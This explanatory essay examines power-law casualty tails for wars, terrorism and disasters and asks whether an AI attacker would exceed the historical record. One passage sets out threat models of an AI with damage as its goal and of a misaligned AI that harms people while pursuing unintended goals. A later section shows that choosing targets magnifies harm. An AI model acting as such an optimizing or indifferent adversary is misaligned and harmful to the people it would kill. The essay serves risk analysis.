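# Deliberate harm and historical casualty tails: would an AI attacker follow the human record?

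## What a casualty tail is, and how chance differs from choice

Most wars, terrorist attacks and disasters kill few people, but a handful kill very many. The casualty tail is the part of a distribution of deaths per event that covers the largest events. These few events account for much of the total harm, and forecasters also use the tail to estimate the probability of catastrophes worse than any on record. They fit a curve to the recorded deaths and extend it past the worst case so far. They have done this for war, terrorism and biological weapons, in some cases as far as human extinction. The method assumes that whatever produced past events will go on producing future ones in the same way. That assumption is open to doubt when the harm comes from an agent that chooses its actions, and more so when the agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the agents in the record were all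 human.

### The power law and its exponent

The curve that researchers fit most often is a power law:

P(deaths > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The left side is the probability that an event kills more than x people, the sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and α is the tail exponent. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event 10^α times rarer, which is ten times rarer if α = 1, a hundred times if α = 2, and about three times if α = 0.5. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail, with more very large events. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, found roughly the α = 1 pattern among catastrophes that cut the population by at least 1%, with about two a century at the 1% level and one every five centuries at 10%.

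Under a power law, going from 10 deaths to 100 reduces the probability by the same factor as going from 10 million to 100 million. This makes extrapolation easy, but it can also produce nonsense. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) gives the example of a United States in which people's heights follow a power law with roughly the real average. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The formula leaves out the physical limits on height. Death tolls also have limits, if only because no event can kill more people than are alive. A tail is truncated if it falls away above some size because something prevents larger events, and a pure power law has no such truncation.

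The fit also usually holds only above some minimum size. For terrorist attacks since 1968, Clauset and his co-authors found that this minimum was 12 deaths, which left 547 of 9,101 fatal attacks in the tail.

Many papers report the density exponent ν instead of the tail exponent α. The probability density at x is the rate at which P(deaths > x) falls as x grows. Differentiating x^(−α) gives a term in x^(−α−1), so ν = α + 1. The two exponents are easy to confuse because Clauset and colleagues use α for the density exponent. Their value of 2.38 for deaths in terrorist attacks corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.38. Anyone who took 2.38 for the tail exponent would conclude that multiplying x by ten makes attacks with more than x deaths 240 times rarer, when the fit gives 24 times.

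The formula gives a finite average death toll only if α is above 1. Below 1, rarer events grow in size faster than they shrink in frequency. Suppose α = 0.5 and the curve starts at one death. Attacks of up to M deaths then add about √M deaths to the average attack, which is about 70 if no attack can kill more than 5,000 people and about 70,000 if the curve runs to 5 billion. Expected harm then depends almost entirely on the casualty ceiling, which is the largest death toll possible given the combined limits set by the attacker, the defenders and the physical world. Past events give little direct information about that ceiling.

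### One extrapolation, step by step

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) make order-of-magnitude estimates of the chance that biological weapons cause human extinction. One of their three models, which they call a naive power law extrapolation, uses α = 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, so the probability that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 0.000014. They assume that there is one attack a year and that one in ten attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, through the breakdown of society or other knock-on effects. Multiplying the three numbers gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 × 10^−6, or 1.4 in a million.

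The estimate for war uses α = 0.41, from 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. The probability that a war kills at least 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.41), or about 0.0001. A new war begins roughly every two years. Assuming that biological weapons cause the deaths in a tenth of wars that large, and that a tenth of those cases end in extinction, the risk of extinction is 5 × 10^−7 a year.

The terrorism figure of 0.5 almost certainly comes from Clauset and colleagues, who report a density exponent of 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks. For that category they had only 19 attacks, and they counted the injured together with the dead. The largest attack, with 5,012 casualties, was in 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. The mean over all 19 attacks was 274, so Tokyo accounts for about 96% of the casualties in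 the sample. Clauset and colleagues themselves describe the Tokyo figure as erroneously high.

The calculation gives the chance of 5 billion people killed or injured, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie use it as the chance of 5 billion killed. How much this matters depends on the fraction of casualties who die. If the same fraction f died in every attack, the tail exponent for deaths would still be 0.5, but the probability of passing any given death toll would be multiplied by f^0.5. At the fraction for the Tokyo attack, about a quarter of one per cent, the estimate falls twentyfold, to about 7 × 10^−8 a year. At the fraction for the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which infected 17 people and killed 5, it falls by a little less than half. If f changes with the size of the attack, the exponent for deaths is no longer 0.5, and 19 attacks are too few to estimate it reliably.

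The assumed rate of one attack a year is also high. Using x^(−0.5) alone assumes that every attack has at least one victim, but the yearly rate is based on 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, and of these only the anthrax letters killed anyone. The terrorism data include 19 attacks, counting chemical ones, or about one every two years.

Even these corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the exponent. Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* analysed an earlier version of the same database and reported a density exponent of 1.8 for the same class of weapon, which is a tail exponent of 0.8. The table recalculates the extinction estimate, changing only α.

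| Tail exponent α | Origin | P(more than 5 billion) | Extinction risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Clauset and colleagues, one standard error lower | 1.2 × 10^−3 | 1.2 × 10^−4 |
| 0.5 | Clauset and colleagues, central value | 1.4 × 10^−5 | 1.4 × 10^−6 |
| 0.7 | Clauset and colleagues, one standard error higher | 1.6 × 10^−7 | 1.6 × 10^−8 |
| 0.8 | Clauset and Young | 1.7 × 10^−8 | 1.7 × 10^−9 |

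The answer varies by a factor of more than 7,000 between one standard error below the estimated slope and one standard error above it. The largest attack in the sample had about 5,000 casualties and the question concerns 5 billion, so the curve must be extended to a million times the largest data point, and any error in the slope compounds over that distance.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie present the figures as first guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Their main worry is that models built on historical data leave out the primary source of future risk, technology that could "radically democratize the ability to build advanced bioweapons". They regard their estimates as conservative for that reason. Most of the corrections above lower the number, but this one raises it by an amount we can't estimate from past attacks.

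### Lower estimates, and a quarrel over what to count

Other power-law fits to war give similar estimates. Vasco Grilo's post *Can a war cause human extinction?* cites a fit by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller that gives any new war a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing at least 8 billion deaths. Grilo thinks such numbers are far too high, and a 2024 follow-up, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, makes the most detailed case for this view.

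Grilo used the Conflict Catalog, Peter Brecke's record of political violence from 1400 to 2000, and expressed each year's deaths as a share of the people then alive. Brecke guessed that the catalog may include 4% of the deaths in 1400 and 10% of those in 1700, so Grilo scaled up the early figures to compensate. Grilo then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years. A fit to nearly half of all years gives an extinction risk of about 0.012% a year, close to what the researcher Stephen Clare had derived from a power law for wars. A fit to the years in which conflict killed more than 0.1% of humanity gives about 0.001% a year. A fit to the 32 worst years gives 8.98 × 10^−12, or about one chance in 110 billion a year.

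The estimate drops sharply because the tail bends at roughly 0.1% of world population. Above that level, years become rarer much faster as the share killed rises than they do below it. Grilo argues that a forecast of extinction should give the most weight to the far end of the tail, which is sensible in principle, and that a bend is to be expected because deaths cannot exceed the number of people. The second argument is weak because conflict killed only about 1% of humanity in the worst year in the series, far too little for that limit to matter. The bend has another cause, presumably something about the wars and those who fought them.

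Those 32 years also provide less information than a sample of 32 might seem to. About thirty of them have severities between 0.6% and 1% of world population, so the fit covers less than a doubling in severity and is then extrapolated a hundredfold. The worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, and Grilo attributes them to a single conflict, the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, so they are hardly independent draws. They also rank highest only because of the correction for missing records, which Brecke called not much better than a wild guess. In the uncorrected data, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

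The choice of curve matters as much here as it did for terrorism. Grilo fitted 111 families of distribution to the worst tenth of years. Across them, the median extinction risk was zero and the 95th percentile was 5.02% a year. Grilo rightly dismisses the higher figure, since at that rate humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. The generalised Pareto distribution, the standard choice in statistical theory for extreme values, gave 0.035% a year, some 40 million times the preferred figure. Grilo sets it aside because it visibly fits the data worse.

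Readers of the posts objected to numbers this small. One calculated that an earlier estimate of the same kind implied one extinction-level war every 15 trillion years, and argued that bombs, machine guns and a connected world had changed the distribution from which wars come. Grilo replied that the figure was a starting point based only on history, not a final judgement. In response to the point about new weapons, Grilo argues that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, and that the tail for those centuries still points to a negligible risk. Grilo thinks it would take extraordinary evidence to raise the estimate by enough orders of magnitude to matter.

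Another reader asked what would happen if the method were applied to AI. Machines in factories and on roads have so far killed a tiny share of the world's population, so the same extrapolation would seem to show that AI, being a machine, is extremely unlikely to kill everyone. Grilo agreed that it would be a mistake to class AI with cars, but maintained that past wars are a much better guide to future wars than past car accidents are to AI.

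That is probably true, and it shifts the disagreement away from curve-fitting. Past harm is a guide to future harm to the extent that the same causes produce both, and no goodness-of-fit test can establish that they do. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* argues that any method of estimating such an extreme outcome leaves deep uncertainty, because the outcome would require events that are very rare or unprecedented in history.

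### Nature and opponents

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (second edition, 1954), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a scientist looking for order as playing against disorganization, which he pictured as one of two devils. The Augustinian devil is only the absence of order, a measure of human weakness. Finding it out may take everything the scientist has, but it does not then change its policy to cause more confusion. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win. He bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it as soon as the other side begins to understand it. Nature is the Augustinian kind, because it is hard to decode but does not invent new ways to prevent decoding. A physicist can therefore have bad days and still be judged by the best ones, while a chess player who blunders once faces an opponent ready to use the mistake.

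Wiener's contrast, which he drew when writing about research and conflict, also applies to casualty statistics. An earthquake is an indifferent process, meaning one that causes harm without choosing anything. Publishing the frequency of large earthquakes does not change it, and strengthening a city's buildings does not make the next earthquake happen elsewhere. An opponent, however, can read the same statistics as the defenders, see which attacks they have prepared for, and try a different one. Past attack frequencies therefore describe how opponents behaved under earlier conditions, including what the defenders did.

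Choice can shrink a casualty tail as well as stretch it. Unlike earthquakes, human attackers can choose to do less damage than they could, which is called motivational restraint. They also face a capability limit, the most damage they are able to do, whatever they want. Aum Shinrikyo illustrates the capability limit. The cult sought biological weapons expressly to cause extinction, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie note, but its worst attack killed 13. The data on that attack reflect what the cult could do and leave out its aim. In *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, the Irregular Warfare Initiative reaches a similar view of terrorism in general, that every route by which terrorists might threaten humanity depends on a rare combination of circumstances, including extreme capability.

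The exponent may result from such limits. Clauset and Young model a contest between attackers and states. The number of potential attacks changes exponentially with their severity at a rate a, which depends on things like cheap weapons, available targets and technology. More severe plans fail more often, at a rate set by b, because states disrupt them or they go wrong. Combining the two exponentials gives a power law with density exponent 1 − a/b, where b is negative. When the two rates are about equal in size, the tail exponent is close to 1. Nobody has measured a and b, and Clauset and Young call the model highly idealized. If anything like it is right, α depends on the ratio of two rates that reflect people and their technology, so we shouldn't expect it to stay the same when either rate changes.

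How an AI system would change matters depends on whose goal is behind the harm, and the word "AI" covers situations that have little in common. An optimizer is an agent that compares its options and takes the one scoring highest on its goal. Three cases need keeping apart:

- **A human uses AI as a tool.** The goal is still a person's, along with whatever restraint that person has. What the AI may change is the capability limit.
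- **An AI has damage as its goal.** This is an optimizing adversary, an optimizer whose goal includes doing damage and which responds to defences. It is Wiener's Manichaean devil in nearly pure form, and it need not share any human reason for stopping.
- **A misaligned AI does damage on the way to something else.** A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. If its goal gives no weight to the people it harms, it is an indifferent optimizer. It has no wish to hurt anyone and no reason to avoid it.

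The last case fits neither of Wiener's devils. Such a system would be as indifferent to human deaths as an earthquake, but it could still work around people who got in its way, as an opponent would.

The argument has three steps. The casualty record reflects limits on what human attackers wanted and could do. An AI may lack those limits. So the record may not bound the harm an AI does. The first step is partly a question of fact, and it could fail if defenders or the physical world cut off the largest events, because an attacker without human limits would then face the same barriers. The second step has to be argued separately for each case, since a terrorist with a better tool still has human motives, while a misaligned AI never had them. A forecaster who accepts the conclusion no longer has grounds to treat a figure like 1.4 × 10^−6, or 8.98 × 10^−12, as an upper limit on the risk from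 AI, but does not yet have grounds for any particular higher figure.

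## Whether deliberate violence has heavier casualty tails than natural hazards

Measured tail exponents give little support to the idea that deliberate violence has a heavier casualty tail than natural hazards. The idea is plausible because attackers, unlike earthquakes, choose their targets. By the same reasoning, an AI that chooses targets better than people do would have a still heavier tail, but these exponents don't test that.

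### Wars and disasters measured the same way

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) provides the most direct comparison, using three databases of armed conflict and one of disasters. For each database, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti set a minimum death toll and estimated the density exponent ν above it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ν that makes the recorded death tolls most probable. A lower ν means a heavier tail.

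For armed conflicts from 1946 to 2008, ν was 1.54 above 1,000 deaths, based on data from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). For wars from 1816 to 2007, it was 1.63 above 3,000 deaths, based on Correlates of War data. For battles from 1989 to 2014, it was 1.64 above 1,000 deaths, based on data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. For disasters from 1900 to 2013 in the international database EM-DAT, ν was 1.51 for earthquakes above 1,000 deaths, 1.65 for storms above 100 deaths, and 1.48 for all disasters together above 5,000 deaths.

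The tail exponents for deliberate violence and natural hazards overlap. Wars have almost the same exponent as storms, and earthquakes have a slightly heavier tail than either. The difference between earthquakes and wars is 0.12, about twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance. Miscellaneous accidents, which are unintentional, have the lightest tail in the comparison, with an exponent of 1.81. The reported exponent for wildfires is 1.51 with a margin of 0.01, but that margin is too small. The standard error is (ν − 1)/√n, where ν is the exponent and n is the number of events in the tail. The database has only 146 wildfires of any size, so the margin must be at least 0.04.

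The disaster and war data both omit or undercount some of the deadliest events. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti count epidemics only within the all-disasters set, so they give no separate exponent for disease. That set contains 38.5 million deaths, fewer than the 50 million in a common estimate for the 1918 influenza alone, so it can't include that pandemic at full size. The figure of 1.48 therefore can't be used to estimate the tail for pandemics. The war data contain 40.2 million deaths over nearly two centuries, fewer than the usual estimates for the Second World War including civilians, because Correlates of War counts mostly combatants. The comparison also largely excludes genocide, the most deliberate form of mass killing.

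Terrorism was the only one of Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's data sets that did not follow the common pattern. They took the attacks from a Wikipedia list of violent events, which is a poor sample because it lists notable attacks, but terrorism also differs from war in the better databases.

### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and colleagues estimated ν = 2.38 for deaths in terrorist attacks, which is well above all the figures for wars and disasters. They compared it with their own figure of 1.80 for wars and concluded that severe events are relatively less common in terrorism than in war between states.

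The exponent ν varied by weapon and by country. When Clauset and colleagues counted the injured together with the dead, ν was 2.6 for attacks with knives, 2.52 for explosives, 2.37 for firearms and 1.9 for fire. Chemical and biological weapons had the heaviest tail, with ν = 1.5, but the support for that estimate was thin. Attacks in the industrialised countries of the OECD had ν = 2.02, against 2.51 elsewhere. Clauset and colleagues thought technology might explain part of that gap, but the OECD attacks were concentrated in eight of the thirty member countries, which suggested to them that politics mattered too.

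Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, asked how likely it was that an attack as large as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 would occur somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. The simplest version of their calculation fits in a few lines. Their database had 13,274 deadly attacks, of which 994 killed at least 10 people. With ν = 2.4, the tail exponent is 1.4, and the chance that one of those 994 attacks kills 2,749 or more, the number their database gives for New York, is

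(2,749 / 10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.00038

With 994 attempts, the chance of at least one such attack is about 32%.

This treats the exponent as exactly known. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard first removed the New York attack from the data. The largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, with about 500 deaths. They then drew attacks at random from the remaining list, putting each one back before the next draw, to make a new list of the same length. They fitted a tail to the new list and calculated the chance of a New York-sized attack. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results, a procedure called a bootstrap.

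A power law starting at 10 deaths gave a probability of 30%. Letting the starting point vary gave 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. A stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than any power law, gave 19%, and a log-normal gave 11%. Clauset and Woodard concluded from this range that the size of the attack was not a statistical outlier, although it killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest.

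International attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, had a heavier tail, with ν = 1.93. They made up 12% of the database, and Clauset and Woodard put the chance of at least one New York-sized attack among them at 48%. The estimate for all attacks together was lower, at 35%. The two figures can't both be exact, because the full set includes the international attacks. Their uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and the contradiction shows how imprecisely these data determine the far tail.

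Unconventional weapons also had heavier tails than guns, knives and explosives, but attackers have seldom used them effectively. Chemical and biological attacks were so rare that, despite their heavier tail, the estimated chance of one on that scale over the whole period was only 2.3%, compared with 37% for explosives.

### The exponents on one scale

Exponents are easier to compare when converted to probabilities. If an event is in the tail, the chance that it reaches 100 times the threshold is 100^(−α), where α = ν − 1.

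| Source of harm | Estimate by | Threshold (deaths) | ν | α | Chance of 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disasters | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 5,000 | 1.48 | 0.48 | 11% |
| Earthquakes | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1,000 | 1.51 | 0.51 | 9.5% |
| Armed conflicts | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1,000 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 8.3% |
| Wars | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 3,000 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 5.5% |
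| Battles | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1,000 | 1.64 | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| Storms | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 100 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 5.0% |
| Accidents | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 100 | 1.81 | 0.81 | 2.4% |
| International terrorist attacks | Clauset and Woodard | 1 | 1.93 | 0.93 | 1.4% |
| All terrorist attacks | Clauset and colleagues | 12 | 2.38 | 1.38 | 0.17% |

The chance is about 10% for earthquakes, 5% for wars and 0.2% for terrorist attacks. Terrorism involves the most deliberate choice of victims of any category in the table, and on this measure it has by far the lightest tail.

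The table compares only the shapes of the tails. It leaves out absolute size, so 100 times the threshold means 100,000 deaths for an earthquake but 1,200 for a terrorist attack. It also leaves out how often events happen, which greatly affects the chance of a very deadly one. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of another attack on the scale of the 2001 New York attack between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 19–46%, depending on the curve they used, if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and at 4–12% with the same curves if there were 400.

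The estimates for war also differ. The chance of a hundredfold larger war would be 15% with the exponent of 0.41 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for their extinction estimate, but 2.5% with the 1.80 from Clauset and colleagues, which is a tail exponent of 0.80. The figure for earthquakes lies between the two. A researcher could make war look more or less extreme than earthquakes just by choosing which wars to include and how to fit them.

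### What counts as one event

A war counts as one event, though it involves thousands of decisions by two or more sides over months or years. The database that Clauset and colleagues used defines a terrorist attack as an assault on one target in one city on one day, so it records the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three separate events. Much of the gap between 5% and 0.2% may come from this difference in how events are counted.

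Even the table's row for battles is based on yearly totals of battle-related deaths in each conflict, not on single battles. The Uppsala dataset behind that row has 1,306 entries, while Uppsala's list of individual events for almost the same period has 135,181. The PRIO figures are also yearly totals.

Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, used the list of individual events to fit a power law to each of the 273 conflicts between 1989 and 2016 that had at least 30 usable events. The mean and median exponents were both 2.5, with 95% of the values between 1.6 and 4.0. The exponents for 60 terrorist organisations also clustered around 2.5. At that value, an event above the power law's threshold has a 0.1% chance of reaching 100 times that threshold, slightly below the figure for terrorism as a whole. Single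 acts of violence therefore have similar tails whether they belong to a war or a terrorist campaign. However, the sample leaves out groups with fewer than 30 attacks, including any that put all their effort into one or two large ones.

The same research group then tested whether adding up such events would produce the heavier tails that others had found for whole wars. In *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019) simulated 1,000 wars, each with its own number of events and its own exponent. They drew the exponents from a bell curve centred on 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. They then added up the deaths in each war and fitted a power law to the totals in samples of 100 wars. Most of the fitted exponents were between 1.5 and 1.7, as they are for real wars.

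The heavier tail comes from differences between wars. A few wars have both an unusually high proportion of large events and a great many events overall, and these become the largest. Adding up events would not be enough, because the sum of a fixed number of events from one power law has the same exponent in its far tail as the events themselves. The assumed spread of exponents probably accounts for much of the effect, since about one simulated war in six has an exponent below 2, where the average event size is infinite. Spagat and colleagues report that the result held under other choices of spread. So wars can have tails almost as heavy as those of earthquakes even if the acts that make them up are no more extreme than terrorist attacks.

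An AI attacker might fit neither unit, the attack or the war. In a war, many people can escalate or hold back, and the enemy responds. A single agent directing many actions towards one goal would make one decision, as in an attack, but the harm would add up over many actions, as in a war. The exponent for attacks gives a 0.2% chance of a hundredfold larger event and the exponent for wars gives about 5%, so the choice of exponent alone changes the forecast about thirtyfold.

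Databases can also mix single events with totals. An entry may report all the bodies delivered to a morgue in a month, which looks like one very deadly event. In Uppsala's data for the civil war in Angola, 36% of the entries were totals of this kind. Spagat and colleagues found that removing them raised the p-value of the power-law fit from 0.14 to 0.81, which means there was less evidence against the power law. They also criticised a rival database, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project (ACLED), for entering 10 deaths whenever the true number was unknown, which creates a large artificial spike at 10.

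Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, nevertheless used ACLED because it covers recent fighting. Their exponents for nine periods between 2023 and 2025 ranged from about 2.5 to 3.5, so the tails were about as heavy as those of terrorism, or lighter. Eight of the nine fits fail even a lenient test of whether the data follow a power law, and Abdou and Johnson describe them as very crude approximations. The fits are therefore only weak evidence against unusually heavy tails.

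### Thresholds, missing records and rival curves

The exponent also depends on where the fit begins. Tenreiro Machado, Pinto and Mendes Lopes (2013), in *Power Law and Entropy Analysis of Catastrophic Phenomena*, sorted EM-DAT's disasters by type and region. In 36 of the 52 combinations with enough data, two power laws described the deaths better than one, and the curve was always steeper in the far tail. They found the same steepening in terrorist attacks for every year they examined between 1980 and 2010. Starting the fit at a higher death toll therefore tends to make a tail look lighter.

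The earthquake exponent was measured above 1,000 deaths and the terrorism exponent above 12, but bringing these thresholds closer together would probably widen the gap between the exponents. For earthquakes in Central and South America, Tenreiro Machado and colleagues found a tail exponent of about 0.5 above roughly 120 deaths and only about 0.25 below, so the frequency of earthquakes falls even more slowly with rising death tolls in the range where most terrorist attacks fall. They fitted straight lines to logarithmic plots by least squares, which Clauset and colleagues warn gives biased exponents, so the exact values deserve little trust. However, the difference from terrorism's 1.38 is large enough to remain even with considerable error.

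The choice of threshold can matter just as much within terrorism. For attacks in OECD countries, Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of an event as deadly as the September 11 attack on New York at 3% when they chose the threshold algorithmically and 22.5% when they fixed it at 10 deaths.

Missing records can also bias the estimated exponent. Undercounting every event by the same proportion leaves it unchanged, but missing mainly small events makes the tail look too heavy. The terrorism database recorded mostly international attacks until 1998 and then added domestic ones. Clauset and colleagues found that ν was around 2 before the change and around 2.5 after it. Clauset and Woodard attribute this to a lighter tail for domestic attacks. The earlier records could also have missed small attacks, and Clauset and Woodard's estimate for international attacks is especially vulnerable to this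 error because the fit starts at a single death.

A different database can change the answer again. In the Global Terrorism Database, which uses a broader definition of terrorism, Clauset and Woodard got ν = 2.91 above 39 deaths. With that exponent, an event 100 times the threshold is more than ten times rarer than with ν = 2.38. But their estimated probability of a New York-sized attack rose to 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. The database has nearly three times as many deadly attacks, and most of the resampled lists gave exponents near 2.4.

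The power law may be the wrong curve. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, and the tail gets steadily steeper as the tolls rise. Over a limited range it can look almost exactly like a power law. Clauset and colleagues rejected the log-normal for terrorist attacks in 2007, but when Clauset and Woodard compared the two curves in the tail alone, they could not tell from the data which fit better. The estimated chance of a New York-sized attack is 30% with the power law and 11% with the log-normal, and the estimates diverge further for attacks larger than any on record.

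Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel tested the power law and the log-normal by prediction. They took a random third of their conflicts, used the fitted exponents to predict the mix of event sizes in the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The power law gave narrower predictions than the log-normal with little or no loss of accuracy. But the test between the two curves compared the number of events with at least 10 deaths to the number with at least 15, and the power law predicted the largest events less well, where data were sparse. The results support the power law for ordinary violence in a war, but don't show which curve fits catastrophes.

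The same doubt applies to disasters. In *Natural disasters, casualties and power laws*, Becerra, Johnson, Meier and colleagues (2012) found strong evidence for a power law when they combined all disasters from 1980 to 2005. Tenreiro Machado and colleagues report that the pattern failed for some individual types, such as floods, so the combined curve may get its shape partly from mixing different types. They also report that the tails Becerra's team found for disasters were heavier than those for modern wars and terrorism, which agrees with the table.

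### What a similar exponent can tell us

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti suggest that wars and natural disasters have similar exponents because similar mechanisms produce them. But quite different processes can produce power laws, so similar exponents don't establish a similar mechanism. For earthquakes, the exponent ν is about 2 for the energy released but 1.51 for deaths, presumably because the toll also depends on where people live and how they build. Clauset and colleagues caution against the analogy between terrorism and natural disasters because policies directed at the political and social causes of terrorism could change its statistics.

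The historical record does not show that deliberate harm generally has heavier casualty tails than natural hazards. Whole wars have tails much like those of earthquakes and storms, and single attacks have lighter ones. Problems with thresholds, databases and fitted curves do not reliably reverse this ordering, although including the missing genocides and pandemics could change it. Deliberate choice could still have a strong effect on the tail that has been masked by restraint, limited ability and the work of defenders. An argument that an AI attacker would have a different tail must therefore explain which of these limits would change and in which direction.

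One theory of human conflict is an example of such an argument. Abdou and Johnson use a model in which groups of fighters merge into larger clusters and scatter when they sense danger, and the deaths in an event are proportional to the size of the cluster involved. When small and large clusters are equally robust, ν is 2.5, which in the table's terms gives a 0.1% chance of an event 100 times the threshold. If large clusters hold together better, as in a regular army, ν falls towards 1.5 and the chance rises towards 10%. If they break up more easily, ν rises towards 3.5 and the chance falls towards 0.001%. If the model is right, an attacker that could coordinate on a large scale without having to scatter would have a much heavier tail than today's insurgents, even if its motives were the same. The fits for Yemen and Syria are too poor to confirm the model, and it describes groups of human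 fighters, so applying it to AI would require evidence that AI attackers follow the same dynamics.

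## Why a chosen target does more damage than a random one

An attacker who compares many targets and picks the one where a strike would do the most damage does more harm than an event that hits one of them at random. The gain is small if the targets are much alike, but it can be a hundredfold if striking a few of them would do far more damage than striking the rest. Comparisons of tail exponents, like those for wars, disasters and terrorism, can miss this effect entirely, because choosing targets can make every attack larger without changing the exponent.

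### The average and the maximum

Suppose N attacks are possible and the damage from each is an independent draw from the same distribution. An indifferent process picks an attack at random, so its expected damage is the average. A perfect chooser knows how much damage each attack would do and wants to do the most, so it picks the attack with the largest of the N draws.

Out of N options, the expected number that do more damage than x is N × P(damage > x). The damage from the worst option is usually near the value of x at which this number falls to one. For N = 1,000, that value differs greatly among three common distributions.

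If damage is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then P(damage > x) = 1 − x. Setting 1,000 × (1 − x) = 1 gives a maximum of about 0.999 among 1,000 targets. The average is 0.5, so an attacker who picks the most damaging target does only about twice as much damage as one who picks at random.

If the damage from each of 1,000 options follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the probability that an option's damage exceeds x is e^(−x). We expect one option to exceed x when 1,000 × e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The expected maximum is a little higher, about 7.5, because the largest option sometimes far exceeds that level. An attacker who chooses the most damaging option therefore does about 7.5 times the average damage.

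The Pareto distribution is a power law that starts at a minimum value. With a minimum of 1 and α = 1.5, P(damage > x) = x^(−1.5), and the most damaging of 1,000 options typically has a value near 1,000^(1/1.5) = 100. A random option averages 3, so choosing the most damaging one multiplies the damage by about 33. The expected maximum is higher, about 270, because a few sets of 1,000 options contain an enormous one.

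| Distribution of damage | Random event (average) | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5, minimum 1 (typical maximum) | 3 | 4.6 | 100 | 10,000 |

Having more options to choose from increases the damage much more when the tail is heavy. Going from 1,000 options to a million barely changes the typical maximum in the uniform case, roughly doubles it in the exponential case, and multiplies it by 100 in the Pareto case.

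Real attack options are not independent, which weakens the effect. If 1,000 possible attacks fall into 50 groups and the attacks within each group would do the same damage, the attacker in effect has 50 options. The expected maximum is then 4.5 in the exponential case, and the typical maximum is about 14 in the Pareto case.

A ceiling on damage also affects a chooser far more than it affects a random process. Suppose damage cannot exceed 50 units, so every Pareto option above 50 does exactly 50. A random event reaches the ceiling about once in 350 times, while a perfect chooser with 1,000 options reaches it 94% of the time. The ceiling lowers the average damage from random events only from 3 to 2.7, but it almost entirely determines the chooser's damage.

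### Random failures and targeted attacks in networks

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared the effects of random and chosen damage on two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. In the other, new nodes joined one at a time and tended to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which the number of links per node follows a power law and a few hubs have very many.

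Albert and colleagues then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, removing the 5% of nodes with the most links doubled the path length, while removing 5% at random had no effect. In the other network, the two methods had similar effects. This matches the arithmetic above, since an attacker gains little by choosing when all the options are nearly equal.

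The effect was larger in a 6,209-node map of the Internet from that period. Removing a random 2.5% of the nodes left the path length unchanged, but removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. When the most connected nodes were removed first, the map broke into isolated fragments after losing about 3% of its nodes, or fewer than 200. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up at 6.7% under the same kind of removal. The number of links per node in the Internet map had a density exponent of 2.48, which is a tail exponent of 1.48, almost the same as in the Pareto example.

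Albert and colleagues report that the network without hubs broke apart after losing about 28% of its nodes. The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives the standard theoretical threshold for random removal as 1 − 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, that is 75%. The 28% figure therefore makes networks without hubs look much more fragile to accidents than they are. The study's results on path length don't depend on that figure.

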